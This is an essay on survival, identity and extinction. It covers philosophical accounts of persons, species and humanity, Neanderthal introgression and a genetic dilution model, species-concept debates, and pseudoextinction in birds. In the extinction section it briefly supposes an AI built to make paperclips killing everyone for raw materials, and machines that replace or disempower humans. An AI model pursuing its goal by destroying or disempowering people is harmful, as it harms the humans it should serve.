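# Could life after humanity count as a success? Personal identity, species identity and values under transformation

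## What it means for a person, a species or humanity to survive change

Philosophers have long asked when a thing survives a change and when the change replaces it with something new. People mostly encounter this question in puzzles about ships and persons, but it applies equally to species and to humanity as a whole. For humanity, the answer affects what people should hope for or fear from the distant future.

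The Neanderthals show why it is hard to say whether a species has survived. The last of them died tens of thousands of years ago, and biologists count them as extinct. Yet many living people carry Neanderthal DNA, because Neanderthals had children with those people's ancestors. How far this counts as survival depends on whether one takes the Neanderthals to have been a stock of genes, a separate population or a way of life.

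A future without human beings could raise the same difficulty. Suppose *Homo sapiens* has disappeared, but its descendants are doing well in heavily redesigned bodies, or machines built by people are running their own civilisation. Some philosophers would call this human extinction. Others would say that humanity had continued in a new form, and a few would welcome it. Part of the disagreement is about words, and it helps to settle that part first.

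### Identity and likeness

"The same" can mean exactly alike or one and the same thing, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Two newly minted coins are the same only in the first sense. An old woman differs from the girl she once was in almost every visible way, but they are the same person at two times. Philosophers call this second kind of sameness numerical identity.

Likeness comes in degrees and can fade along a series, so each generation may closely resemble its parents while the thousandth hardly resembles the first. Numerical identity, on the usual view, does not come in degrees, and it carries across any number of steps. If A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Slow change makes it hard to tell whether the original thing still exists, because all the likeness can disappear without any one step at which the thing plainly stopped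 existing.

The standard example is the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch writes that the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone saved the old planks and reassembled them into a second ship. The repaired ship has an unbroken history and the rebuilt one has the original timber, but they cannot both be the ship Theseus sailed, because they are two different ships. A pilgrim who wants to touch the wood that Theseus touched will prefer the rebuilt ship, while a harbour master who has kept the repaired ship's logbook for years will prefer that one. They could know every fact about the planks and still disagree, and it is an open question whether there is any further fact that would settle which of them is right.

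### What persons and species are

Whether something has survived depends on what sort of thing it is. Philosophers have two main accounts of persons. According to animalism, which Eric Olson defends, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does, even in a coma with no prospect of waking. The rival account, which goes back to John Locke, holds that a person lasts through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link someone at one time to someone at another. The later memories have to come from the earlier experiences, so likeness alone is not enough.

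People rarely have to choose between the psychological and animalist views in ordinary life, because body and mind stay together. They would have to choose if someone's mind were successfully transferred to a computer. Many who hold the psychological view could say that the person had moved to the computer. Animalists hold that a person is an organism, so they would say that the person had either died or stayed behind. Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what people should care about in such cases.

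Biologists and philosophers have given at least three accounts of what a species is. The one most students learn, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. This works well for animals alive at the same time but poorly over long periods, because living animals can't breed with their remote ancestors and we can only guess whether they would have. An older account treats a species as a kind defined by its traits, like gold, so that anything with the right traits belongs to it, wherever it came from. The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in 1974, and the philosopher David Hull, a few years later, argued instead that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are parts of it much as cells are parts of a body.

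If birds indistinguishable from dodos evolved on another planet, dodos would exist again if the species is a kind. If it is an individual, the dodo ended in the seventeenth century, and the new birds merely look like it. Likewise, a human body assembled from raw chemicals, with no human ancestors, would belong to *Homo sapiens* only if the species is a kind, while a descendant with four arms and an altered genome might still be part of the human lineage, the line of ancestors and descendants. Biologists follow rival rules for how far a lineage can change before the ancestral species has ended.

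### What people mean by "humanity"

"Humanity" is more ambiguous than "species". It can mean the species *Homo sapiens*, including past and future members, or all the people now alive, which is roughly the dictionary sense. Some writers use it for a project shared across generations, made up of science, the arts and the slow improvement of institutions. Others use it for anything that has certain values or capacities, such as reason or the ability to respond to moral argument, regardless of what kind of body it has.

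In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns argues that writers on extinction switch between these senses, often because they include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it. She starts from the plain definition, that humanity is all human beings collectively and ends when the last of them dies. She then describes three futures in which people are still alive. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, so art, science and complex language stop. In "Hell on Earth", every life is wretched, whether because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns expects most people to feel that humanity is over in all three, which would show that they don't use the word to mean only the species.

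That inference has a gap, which she acknowledges. Humanity might have survived in Hell on Earth but lost what made its survival worth wanting. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives people a reason to help it flourish rather than merely survive. Finneron-Burns points out that Frick's text does not settle whether humanity would cease to exist when it stopped flourishing or continue to exist without its value. The difference matters for the people in Hell on Earth because, if humanity still exists, it might recover.

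Finneron-Burns finds a similar ambiguity in one of Frick's arguments. If the reason to avoid extinction were to have more happy people, then trillions of people living at once would do as well as the same number spread over ages. Frick replies that one can cherish a thing for its own sake without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns asks what "instances" refers to. If Frick means humanity, there is only one, so talk of further instances makes no sense. If he means individual humans, people could cherish one another and have no children, and the species would die out within a lifetime, which Frick has told her he does not intend. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones, unlike the Great Sphinx of Giza, which can be preserved without carving another. She leaves vague how many trees make a forest or how many people make a humanity.

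Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, and Nick Bostrom, who did much to start the academic study of extinction risk, both use "humanity" in ways that do not require human beings. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord talks about humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but adds that his term should include any new kinds of moral agent that arise. Finneron-Burns remarks that when Ord writes of "our potential", he can hardly mean hers, since she is forty, expects to live about forty-three more years and doubts that she will make any scientific discoveries in that time. He means the potential of something that continues while every individual in it is replaceable. Minds copied from human brains and run on computers could continue it, as could conscious artificial intelligence.

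Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity has ended in a world of brilliant and contented machines, and she thinks such a world is no better than human extinction. To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes the symphonies, but people feel kinship with their own kind and need not be indifferent.

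Her definition does openly what she found others doing without saying so. She allows that the practice need not be a mistake, so she is not inconsistent, but the definition has problems. It gives anyone who lacks the feeling of kinship little reason to accept it. It also makes the sentence "humanity is suffering terribly" false of Hell on Earth, which is just the case where one would want to use it. And it treats evolved descendants oddly. Finneron-Burns supposes that a later species of *Homo* would probably have greater capacities than *Homo sapiens*, but natural selection does not guarantee this, and in one of the scenarios she takes from Bostrom, people evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent.

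### Ways of going extinct

The meanings of "extinction" divide along the same lines. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six types of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes next. In Torres's example, genetic engineering produces a new posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining members of the old species later die out. Final extinction also requires that humanity have no successors, as when an asteroid kills everyone and leaves no descendants or thinking machines behind. Normative extinction happens when humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's example is a world in which intelligent machines have replaced *Homo sapiens* but, because of their design, have no conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that nothing can have value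 without consciousness would see no more value in that world than in one with no successors.

Torres uses "successor" broadly, for anything that comes after humanity. Taken literally, this would include beetles, so the word has to mean something that takes humanity's place. A successor still need not be friendly or familiar. If an artificial intelligence built to make paperclips killed everyone for raw materials, that would be terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the machine would remain. A narrower term, "heirs", is useful for successors that have a real link to humanity through descent, human makers, or inherited culture and values. The paperclip machine is an heir in the thin sense that people made it. It has no value continuity with them, which would require it to care about what they cared about because they did.

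Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, draws on Torres's longer history of the subject but uses a simpler distinction between two kinds of extinction. Phyletic extinction is the end of a particular species, and normative extinction is the loss of one or more properties that people think matter. Either could happen without the other. If an artificial intelligence outlived humans, some people might see it as a "spiritual heir" that preserved what they valued after the species was gone. In the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, *Homo sapiens* is still alive, but what the astronauts would call humanity has vanished. Mantella's "normative" is therefore wider than Torres's, which applies only where there are successors. The Stupid Virus would count as normative extinction under Mantella's definition but apparently not under Torres's. Biologists use "phyletic extinction" more narrowly, for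 the end of a species whose descendants live on classified as another species. They also call this pseudoextinction, and Torres's posthuman example would be a human case of it.

Mantella suspects that almost anyone in the West would give up membership of *Homo sapiens* if they could keep the ability to feel, think, speak and judge. Finneron-Burns suspects that many would insist on human bodies. Neither author offers survey evidence for these guesses about other people's intuitions.

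### When successors count

An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's original sense, is the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. The EA Forum's reference entry *Human extinction* defines extinction narrowly, as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*, and lists it as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe in Ord's typology. But Ord uses "humanity" in a wider sense, so new moral agents could carry humanity on even if every member of *Homo sapiens* died, which the entry counts as extinction.

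In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) classify the biological end of the species as existential on the explicit assumption that it would also destroy humanity's future prospects. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. They also describe the converse case, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where their civilisation is going. This can be an existential catastrophe without extinction. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom goes further and suggests that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

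The table shows how the definitions apply to five futures if consciousness is the property that successors must have and the Stupid Virus has no cure.

| Future | Torres's terms | Humanity, as Finneron-Burns defines it | Existential catastrophe, if conscious successors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing takes humanity's place | Terminal and final | Ended | Yes |
| Redesigned descendants flourish after *Homo sapiens* dies out | Terminal only | Unclear: are their bodies human? | No |
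| Conscious machines flourish after *Homo sapiens* dwindles away | Terminal only | Ended | No |
| Machines without consciousness replace *Homo sapiens* | Terminal and normative | Ended | Yes |
| The Stupid Virus | None of the three | Ended | Yes |

People who reach different verdicts on the conscious machines may agree on all the facts about them, including how many there are, how they live and how they feel. The political moral Torres draws is that someone who warns against "human extinction" may be quite content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear. The passages Torres quotes from Bostrom and Ord show that both would accept, and even hope for, a transformed humanity, but not that they are indifferent to how the old one ends. Someone can welcome a change that people choose over many generations and still think that killing everyone now alive would be a monstrous crime, whatever came afterwards.

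Asking whether humanity "survived" a particular change settles less than it seems to. It is more useful to ask what continues, what ends, who would judge the result good, and by what standard. Genes, bodies, memories, institutions and concerns may each continue or end, and some can last a long time without the others. The people alive before a change may also judge it by a different standard from the beings who come after it. Redesigned descendants might be delighted with their lives partly because the redesign changed what delights them. Their approval would then be weak evidence that their ancestors had reason to want the redesign.

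## Neanderthals: extinct, absorbed or both

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their lineage split from that of modern humans at least half a million years ago, and the two met again when modern humans spread out of Africa. ("Modern humans" here means the people who left Africa in that expansion and their African relatives, whether or not Neanderthals belonged to the same species.) The two groups interbred, and living people still carry Neanderthal DNA as a result. Geneticists call this lasting transfer of genes from one population to another introgression.

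### What living people inherited

Most people whose ancestry lies outside sub-Saharan Africa inherited 1 to 2 percent of their genome from Neanderthals. Some Africans have a smaller amount, probably because people with Neanderthal ancestors moved back to Africa from Eurasia.

Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, dated the interbreeding by comparing 59 ancient and 275 present-day genomes. In each generation, paired chromosomes exchange pieces before a parent passes them on, so stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter over time, and their length shows roughly how many generations have passed. Iasi and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of Neanderthal DNA in living people came from a single extended period of interbreeding, between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

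Some people who lived close to the time of interbreeding had a larger share of Neanderthal DNA. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* reports 3.0 to 3.8 percent for three individuals from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria and 6.4 percent for Oase1, a man with a close Neanderthal relative. The average for the other ancient and living people in the study is 1.9 percent.

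Natural selection acted on the Neanderthal DNA quickly, mostly within about 100 generations. It favoured some variants, including ones that affect immunity, skin pigmentation and metabolism, and removed many others. Almost nobody has Neanderthal DNA in some long regions of the genome, which geneticists call deserts. According to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024), these deserts formed soon after the interbreeding and were already present in people who lived 30,000 to 45,000 years ago.

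Researchers disagree about exactly where the deserts are. Chen, Velazquez-Arcelay and Capra (2025), in *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity*, compared five published sets and found eight regions, on chromosomes 3, 7 and 8, that appear in all of them. One overlaps *ROBO1*, a gene involved in brain development and language. The X chromosome has less Neanderthal DNA than the other chromosomes in every map that covers it, perhaps because some hybrids were less healthy or less fertile.

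People with 1 or 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry carry different pieces of the Neanderthal genome, so much more of it survives across the population than in any one person. In *Decoding triancestral origins, archaic introgression, and natural selection in the Japanese population*, one participant has about 49 million bases, or letters, of Neanderthal DNA, while the participants together have pieces covering 772 million. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* uses a more varied sample, with people from around the world, and reconstructs 1,679 million bases of Neanderthal sequence, which is more than half the length of a human genome. Yet each Indian participant has only about 1.5 percent Neanderthal ancestry.

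Chen and colleagues report an even larger figure. They compared twelve published maps of Neanderthal DNA in living people and found that about 77 percent of the human genome is marked as introgressed in at least one map. This total includes every map's mistakes, so it does not mean that 77 percent of the Neanderthal genome survives. The maps come from different statistical methods, no one has an independent record to check them against, and 17.1 percent of the marked bases appear in only one map.

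Only about 129 million bases, between 4 and 5 percent of the genome, appear in every map in this comparison by Chen and colleagues, who left out one map because it covered just four people. This figure probably underestimates how much survives, because one of the maps they compared covers just 99 people from Utah and lacks a further 198 million bases that all the others include.

A perfect map of Neanderthal DNA in living people would show the places in the genome where at least one person has a copy inherited from a Neanderthal, but not how much of what was distinctive about Neanderthals has survived. At most of those places, Neanderthals and modern humans had the same DNA letters, so the inherited copy makes no difference. Where Neanderthals differed from one another, a single surviving copy preserves only one of their versions.

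### Could interbreeding alone have ended them?

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that interbreeding could in principle have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes without any catastrophe. In the model, many small Neanderthal tribes live alongside a modern human population large enough never to run out of migrants. From time to time, a few modern humans join a tribe and replace an equal number of its members, so its size stays the same. The model assumes that the genes it tracks have no effect on survival, choice of mate or number of children.

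Take one place in the genome where the two populations had different versions of a gene. Let χ be the fraction of a tribe's reproducing adults who are newcomers in each round of immigration. The newcomers have only the modern human version, so each round multiplies the Neanderthal version's share by 1 − χ. If the tribe starts out wholly Neanderthal, the share after *j* rounds is

*q* = (1 − χ)^*j*

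Everyone has two copies, one from each parent. Once the newcomers' descendants have mixed in, which takes about 50 years, a person has two modern human copies with probability (1 − *q*)², two Neanderthal copies with probability *q*², and one of each with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose χ is 2/30, or two newcomers among every thirty reproducing adults. For 99 percent of people to have only the modern human version, (1 − *q*)² must reach 0.99, so *q* must fall to about 0.005. That takes 77 rounds, or about 11,500 years at one round every 150 years.

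| Rounds | Years, at 150 a round | Neanderthal share of copies | People with two Neanderthal copies | People with one of each | People with two modern human copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1,500 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 40 | 6,000 | 6% | 0.4% | 12% | 88% |
| 77 | 11,550 | 0.5% | 0.002% | 1% | 99% |

With a round every 50 years, the same change takes less than 4,000 years. Amadei and colleagues think 10,000 to 30,000 years is a reasonable range for how long the two populations overlapped. For the change to take that long, χ would have to be between 0.008 and 0.08.

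The 99 percent applies to one place in the genome, so it does not mean that 99 percent of people have no Neanderthal DNA. If the same odds hold independently at ten places, about 10 percent of people have a Neanderthal copy at one or more of them, and with thousands of places nearly everyone has some. This fits what geneticists find today but only weakly supports the model, which does not predict a Neanderthal share of 1 to 2 percent. In the model, the share stays wherever it was when immigration stopped.

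The ancient genomes are harder to reconcile with the model, because late Neanderthals show little modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, who lived around 40,000 years ago, had only about 2 percent. That is less than a Neanderthal from the Altai mountains in Siberia had some 80,000 years earlier. They reply that the model describes an average and that geography or culture could have kept some groups apart. On their account, most tribes were already largely modern human by the time of the Vindija Neanderthal, and those we still recognise as Neanderthals came from the few remaining isolated groups.

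A larger sample has since made this reply less convincing. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied remains from Belgium and France and brought the number of Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA to sixteen. None shows recent modern human ancestry. Recent mixing would have left long unbroken stretches of modern human DNA, but the longest candidate in the genomes they tested was less than half the length they expected. By contrast, all thirteen modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes date from before 40,000 years ago have Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

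If most tribes had passed through the middle rows of the table, we might expect to find someone with a quarter or half of their ancestry from the other group. No one in either group has a share near that size. But sixteen individuals is a small sample, many of them come from one region, and researchers may have selected bones that looked Neanderthal. Dilution could still have happened elsewhere, but these genomes show no sign of it in north-western Europe.

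Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several reasons for the imbalance. One possibility is that all later modern humans descend from a population that mixed with Neanderthals early in its expansion, while interbreeding affected only a few local Neanderthal groups. Another is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. In that case, the Neanderthal groups would have lost people to their neighbours but stayed genetically Neanderthal until the last group died out.

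Neanderthals may also have disappeared for reasons that have little to do with interbreeding. Small, scattered groups may have suffered from inbreeding, a shortage of mates or a run of bad luck in births and deaths. Abrupt climate change, a volcanic eruption or new diseases may have killed many of them, and modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and territory. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, name demography as the main factor. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations and no fall in genetic diversity over time, which counts against slow genetic decline as the main cause but not against bad luck in small groups.

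These explanations can be combined, and Amadei and colleagues don't claim that dilution was the only cause. According to *Understanding human evolutionary history*, a report on a Swedish symposium, the geneticist Svante Pääbo, whose group sequenced the Neanderthal genome, has used the phrase "leaky replacement", meaning that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals but took in some of their genes first. On present evidence, this describes the outcome better than dilution does.

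### One species or two

Whether a species ended with the Neanderthals depends partly on whether they were a species. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne argues that they were not in *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens, not a different species* (2026), published on his website Why Evolution Is True. He applies Mayr's interbreeding test, which here means asking whether the two populations produced fertile offspring when they met. Living people have Neanderthal genes, so some hybrids must have been fertile. Coyne therefore counts Neanderthals as at most a subspecies, *Homo sapiens neanderthalensis*.

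Coyne prefers this definition because it helps explain why living things fall into separate groups at all. Groups that live in the same place stay distinct because barriers prevent them from interbreeding freely, so a biologist studying how species arise has to find out how those barriers arise. He does not require the barriers to be perfect, and he admits that deciding how much interbreeding is too much is somewhat subjective.

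Meneganzin and Stringer (2024), in *Homo sapiens, Neanderthals and Speciation Complexity in Palaeoanthropology*, defend the opposite view. They see speciation as a process that begins when populations live apart and continues as differences accumulate. In a press release from the Natural History Museum in London, Chris Stringer says that this process had been going on for more than 400,000 years and was in its final stage when the Neanderthals died out. By then they differed from modern humans in their ribcage, pelvis, way of coping with cold and many other traits, and barriers to interbreeding were developing. According to the release, if interbreeding were enough to make two populations one species, hundreds of recognised species of mammals and birds would lose their status.

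Cave bears are a good test of that last argument. Barlow, Cahill and Hartmann (2018), in *Partial genomic survival of cave bears in living brown bears*, found that brown bears get 0.9 to 2.4 percent of their genome from cave bears, which died out some 24,000 years ago. Living people get about the same share from Neanderthals. If any fertile hybrids made two populations one species, the cave bear would have been a kind of brown bear. Barlow told National Geographic that cave bears are extinct "by any standard definition", although their gene pool has not been erased. Coyne could answer that the two kinds of bear interbred too rarely to count as one species, but then he would need to say how much interbreeding is enough.

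The genetic evidence fits both accounts. The surviving Neanderthal DNA shows that some hybrids were fertile, as Coyne's account requires. The deserts and the scarcity of Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome suggest that some hybrids did worse than others, as expected if reproductive barriers were forming. Coyne and Stringer know the same facts but disagree about what should count as a species.

David Hillis, a biologist whose post prompted Coyne's article, agrees with him about the Neanderthals for a different reason. In the comments, he compares species to rivers. A river that divides around an island and rejoins is still one river, and he thinks two human populations that diverged and then merged were likewise one species. Like Ghiselin and Hull, he treats a species as an individual. Coyne objects that if a species is just a separate line of descent, any animals stranded on an island would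 become a new species the moment they were cut off. Hillis's comparison also assumes that the two populations merged. If the Neanderthals mostly died out and left a few genes behind, a better comparison would be a river that dries up after a little of its water has seeped into a neighbouring one.

The Neanderthals had been a distinct population for hundreds of thousands of years when that population ended 40,000 years ago. This was the end of a species if Stringer is right, but not if Coyne or Hillis is right. The classification doesn't change who died, which genes survived, or the fact that some Neanderthals have living descendants.

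The dispute also doesn't settle whether Neanderthals were people who mattered as we do. A taxonomist can have good reasons to put them in a separate species and still think that killing one would have been murder. In *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, Peeters and Zwart (2020) describe how researchers came to see Neanderthals as basically human but kept looking for the trait that set "us" apart. They trace this search to a wish to keep humans unique.

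### From ancestry to survival

A person can have Neanderthal ancestors, carry Neanderthal genes, belong to a population that continues the Neanderthal one, or share a way of life that continues the Neanderthals' own, and each of these can be true without the others. People sometimes conflate them when they reason that, because we have Neanderthal ancestors, the Neanderthals never really died out.

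A person can descend from someone without carrying any of their DNA. The number of places in a family tree doubles with every generation back, but DNA is passed down in a limited number of pieces, so far enough back, most of a person's ancestors have left that person no DNA. A person can also share a gene with Neanderthals without having inherited it from them, because modern humans and Neanderthals both inherited much of their DNA from common ancestors.

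Nearly everyone outside Africa has Neanderthal ancestors and carries some of their DNA, but some Neanderthal lines of descent have disappeared. One example is the line traced by mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* recounts how Pääbo's team found that a Neanderthal's mitochondrial sequence lay outside the range of variation in living people. This suggests that nobody alive descends from a Neanderthal through an unbroken line of mothers.

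Whether the Neanderthal population continued is a different question, and the DNA of living people is a poor guide to it. In one hypothetical case, modern human groups grow, take in a few Neanderthals, outlast the rest and end up with a Neanderthal share of 1.5 percent. In another, a Neanderthal tribe keeps taking in modern humans, as in the dilution model, until its Neanderthal share has also fallen to 1.5 percent. With two newcomers for every thirty adults, that takes about 61 rounds. The descendants in the two cases might be genetically indistinguishable, but in the second case the Neanderthal tribe never stops existing, because children are born into it in every generation. It continues in the same way as a village where new families gradually replace the old ones.

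So a population can continue after losing nearly all its original genes, and it can also end while some of its genes survive. Amadei and colleagues suggest that dilution would be a disappearance "rather than a true extinction". That is reasonable if what matters is that the group continues. Someone who cares about the Neanderthals' distinctive genes and bodies would say that dilution ended them as surely as an ice age could have, only more slowly. The late Neanderthal genomes suggest a history closer to the one in which modern humans took in a few Neanderthals and outlasted the rest, and in that history the Neanderthal population also ended.

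There is even less evidence that their way of life continued. Zwart points out in *Neanderthals and us* that archaeologists have now found among Neanderthals many of the habits they once took as signs of "modern" behaviour. If a way of life means, in general terms, planning, using fire and caring for the sick, then theirs continues today. But modern humans lived that way too, so it would have continued even if the two populations had never met.

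Particular Neanderthal traditions could have lasted only if someone learned them from Neanderthals and passed them on. That may have happened, since the Natural History Museum's release mentions an exchange of behaviours as well as genes, but no one has traced a living custom back to them. Neanderthals probably had no single way of life. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues describe two Belgian sites, Spy and Goyet, whose inhabitants were genetically close. The bones at Spy suggest deliberate burial, though some researchers doubt it, while those at Goyet suggest cannibalism.

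Neanderthals plainly have living descendants, who carry scattered Neanderthal genes. This does not mean that Neanderthals themselves survive, because a whole depends on how its parts are organised as well as on whether they exist. A dead man's heart, liver and kidneys may work for years in four transplant patients, but the man is still dead. Neanderthal genes once worked together by the thousands to build a Neanderthal body. Those that remain now work among modern human genes, and natural selection has removed many that worked badly in that setting.

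The comparison with a body is imperfect because a population is more loosely organised. It can survive the loss of any one member, and no particular gene is as vital to it as the heart is to a person. But a population is still organised by who has children with whom and who raises them. The Neanderthals' organisation ended when their last group was gone.

### How much would be enough?

A share larger than 1 or 2 percent might count as survival, but any threshold seems arbitrary, including the obvious one of half. In the dilution example, the Neanderthal share falls below half in the eleventh round, but that round is otherwise no different from the tenth or the twelfth. A few newcomers arrive, as before, and no one in the tribe would have reason to think that their people had just died out.

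The total amount of DNA is no better as a measure, because it would imply that Neanderthals are doing better now than they ever did while they existed. Some seven billion people have ancestry from outside sub-Saharan Africa, and at about 1.5 percent each they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as roughly a hundred million Neanderthals would. Amadei and colleagues cite estimates that no more than about 70,000 Neanderthals were ever alive at once.

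A hypothesis about Neanderthal origins suggests that even 5 percent might be enough if other things continued. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, starts from a mismatch in Neanderthal DNA. Most of it points to a separation from the modern human line about 700,000 to 800,000 years ago. But their mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers, and their Y chromosomes, which pass only from fathers to sons, are closer to ours and point to a separation around 350,000 to 500,000 years ago.

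Reich proposes that a group related to early modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, bringing a new way of making stone tools, the Levallois technique. At the edge of the expansion, the newcomers were few and had children with local people. Their numbers then grew, which multiplied the local genes they had acquired, and the same thing happened in the next territory. By the end, about 95 percent of the group's genes were local, although it had kept its toolmaking technique.

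Reich tested the idea by simulating an expansion across a grid of 400 territories, in which the newcomers could live at twice the density of the locals. In many runs the local genes took over, as he expected. The weak point is that either the Y chromosomes or the mitochondrial DNA should have become local too. For example, if membership passed from father to son, the newcomers' Y chromosomes survived but their mitochondrial DNA almost always disappeared, unless it gave carriers an advantage of at least 5 percent. Reich presents the simulation as proof only that such a history is possible.

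If it did happen, an expanding people kept its tools and continued to exist as a group while losing about 95 percent of its original genes. One could say that this people survived and became the Neanderthals, or that the local Europeans survived, since most of the genes were theirs, and merely adopted foreign tools. The percentages measure how much of the gene pool came from each side, but choosing between these descriptions requires deciding whether genes, group membership or traditions matter most. That may be why no percentage looks right as a threshold.

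### Absorption and merger

In the cases so far, one population absorbs the other. Two populations might instead merge on equal terms, each contributing half of the genes and half of the customs. The merged population could not be numerically identical to both, since they were two populations before they met, and their equal contributions leave no reason to identify it with one rather than the other. So on a strict view, both populations cease to exist when they merge, even if nobody died early and everything was passed on.

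It would be strange to mourn this apparent double extinction. If two villages grow together into a town, neither still exists as a separate place, but their inhabitants may have lost nothing they cared about. Hillis would say that the villages are now parts of something larger. This description keeps more of the ordinary idea of survival, while still allowing that the villages have stopped existing separately.

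Everyone alive today may descend from a similar mixing of populations. Reich cites a model in which the ancestors of all modern humans, Africans included, came from two lineages that separated about 1.5 million years ago and came together again around 300,000 years ago. One contributed roughly 80 percent of the genes and the other 20 percent. It is not obvious whether the smaller lineage was absorbed or helped to found a new population. "Merger" seems the right word for an even split and "absorption" for a split of 98 to 2, but no exact point separates the two.

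When two populations of similar size merge, each has a good chance of passing on its customs and concerns along with its genes. A small minority that joins a large majority usually has to live as the majority does, so its descendants may keep little except its DNA. Genetic shares do not show whether the minority joined willingly or what it had to give up, and even equal shares could come from peaceful marriages or from conquest and rape.

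No one knows what Neanderthals hoped would outlast them, so any judgement of how things turned out for them involves guesswork. A Neanderthal mother whose children grew up safely among the newcomers might have thought things had turned out well for the people she cared about most. A childless man in the last band in his valley would have had little reason to think so, and it is hard to see why it should have consoled him to learn that strangers would one day inherit 2 percent of their DNA from people like him.

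## Birds and dire wolves: survival by descent or by likeness

Neanderthals left descendants who carry a little of their DNA. Birds have a much closer tie to the dinosaurs, because an unbroken line of descent connects every living sparrow to small feathered dinosaurs of the Jurassic period. Yet a sparrow has little in common with most dinosaurs. In 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences presented white wolves as dire wolves. It had designed them to resemble a predator that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago, but made them from grey wolf cells. If survival means descent, some dinosaurs are still here and the dire wolf is gone, but if it means likeness, nearly everything people picture as a dinosaur is gone and the dire wolf may be back.

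### How a species can end without dying out

Many biologists now count birds as dinosaurs because they define a group as an ancestor and all its descendants. By this definition, dinosaurs never died out. An older classification puts birds in a separate class, which means dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. On either view, birds are the only branch that survived, and *Triceratops* and *Tyrannosaurus* have no living descendants.

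It is harder to say what happened to the particular species from which birds descend. A lineage can branch, or it can change without dividing, which biologists call anagenesis. Palaeontologists sometimes give different names to successive stages of an unbranched lineage, called chronospecies. When one stage replaces another, the earlier stage's disappearance is called pseudoextinction because the lineage continues.

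Pseudoextinction is hard to tell from ordinary extinction in fossils. *Hyracotherium*, a small early relative of the horse, is pseudoextinct if horses descend from it. If they descend from one of its cousins, it died out. The bones do not show which happened. The palaeontologist David Archibald estimated that up to a quarter of the extinctions recorded in some early mammal lineages were pseudoextinctions. Others expect far fewer, because they think most species change little after they appear and most new ones arise by branching.

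### Four rules for when an ancestor ends

Everyone agrees that a species ends when its last member dies and leaves no descendants. Biologists disagree about species that do leave descendants.

Under one rule, a lineage that never splits remains a single species however much it changes. The rule is attractive because any dividing line would separate parents from children who are almost exactly like them. But it also allows very different animals to belong to one species. If a line of fish had evolved into mammals without ever branching, the fish and the mammals would be the same species.

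The rule does not settle what happens when a lineage does split. Willi Hennig, the German entomologist who founded the modern method of classifying organisms by descent, added that the ancestor ends at every split and that both branches are new species. The usual argument for this convention, similar to the one about merged populations, is that an ancestor cannot be identical to two species, and descent alone gives no reason to pick one of them. But under this convention, a species can end even though none of its members has changed.

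Many palaeontologists instead use a trait rule, under which a species ends when its traits have changed enough. This suits people who work with bones, but they have to decide which traits count and how much change is enough. The biologist D. J. Kornet proposed a stricter version, in which a species ends once a new trait has spread to every member of its lineage. Nobody then has to judge how much change is enough, but a trivial trait could end a species.

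Under a fourth rule, the ancestor survives a split if a parent population persists while a new species branches off. On the usual account, polar bears branched off from brown bears and adapted to hunting on sea ice, while brown bears elsewhere went on much as before. Few people would say that the brown bear died out when polar bears became a separate species, but Hennig's convention implies that it did, and that the brown bears alive today belong to a species no older than the polar bear.

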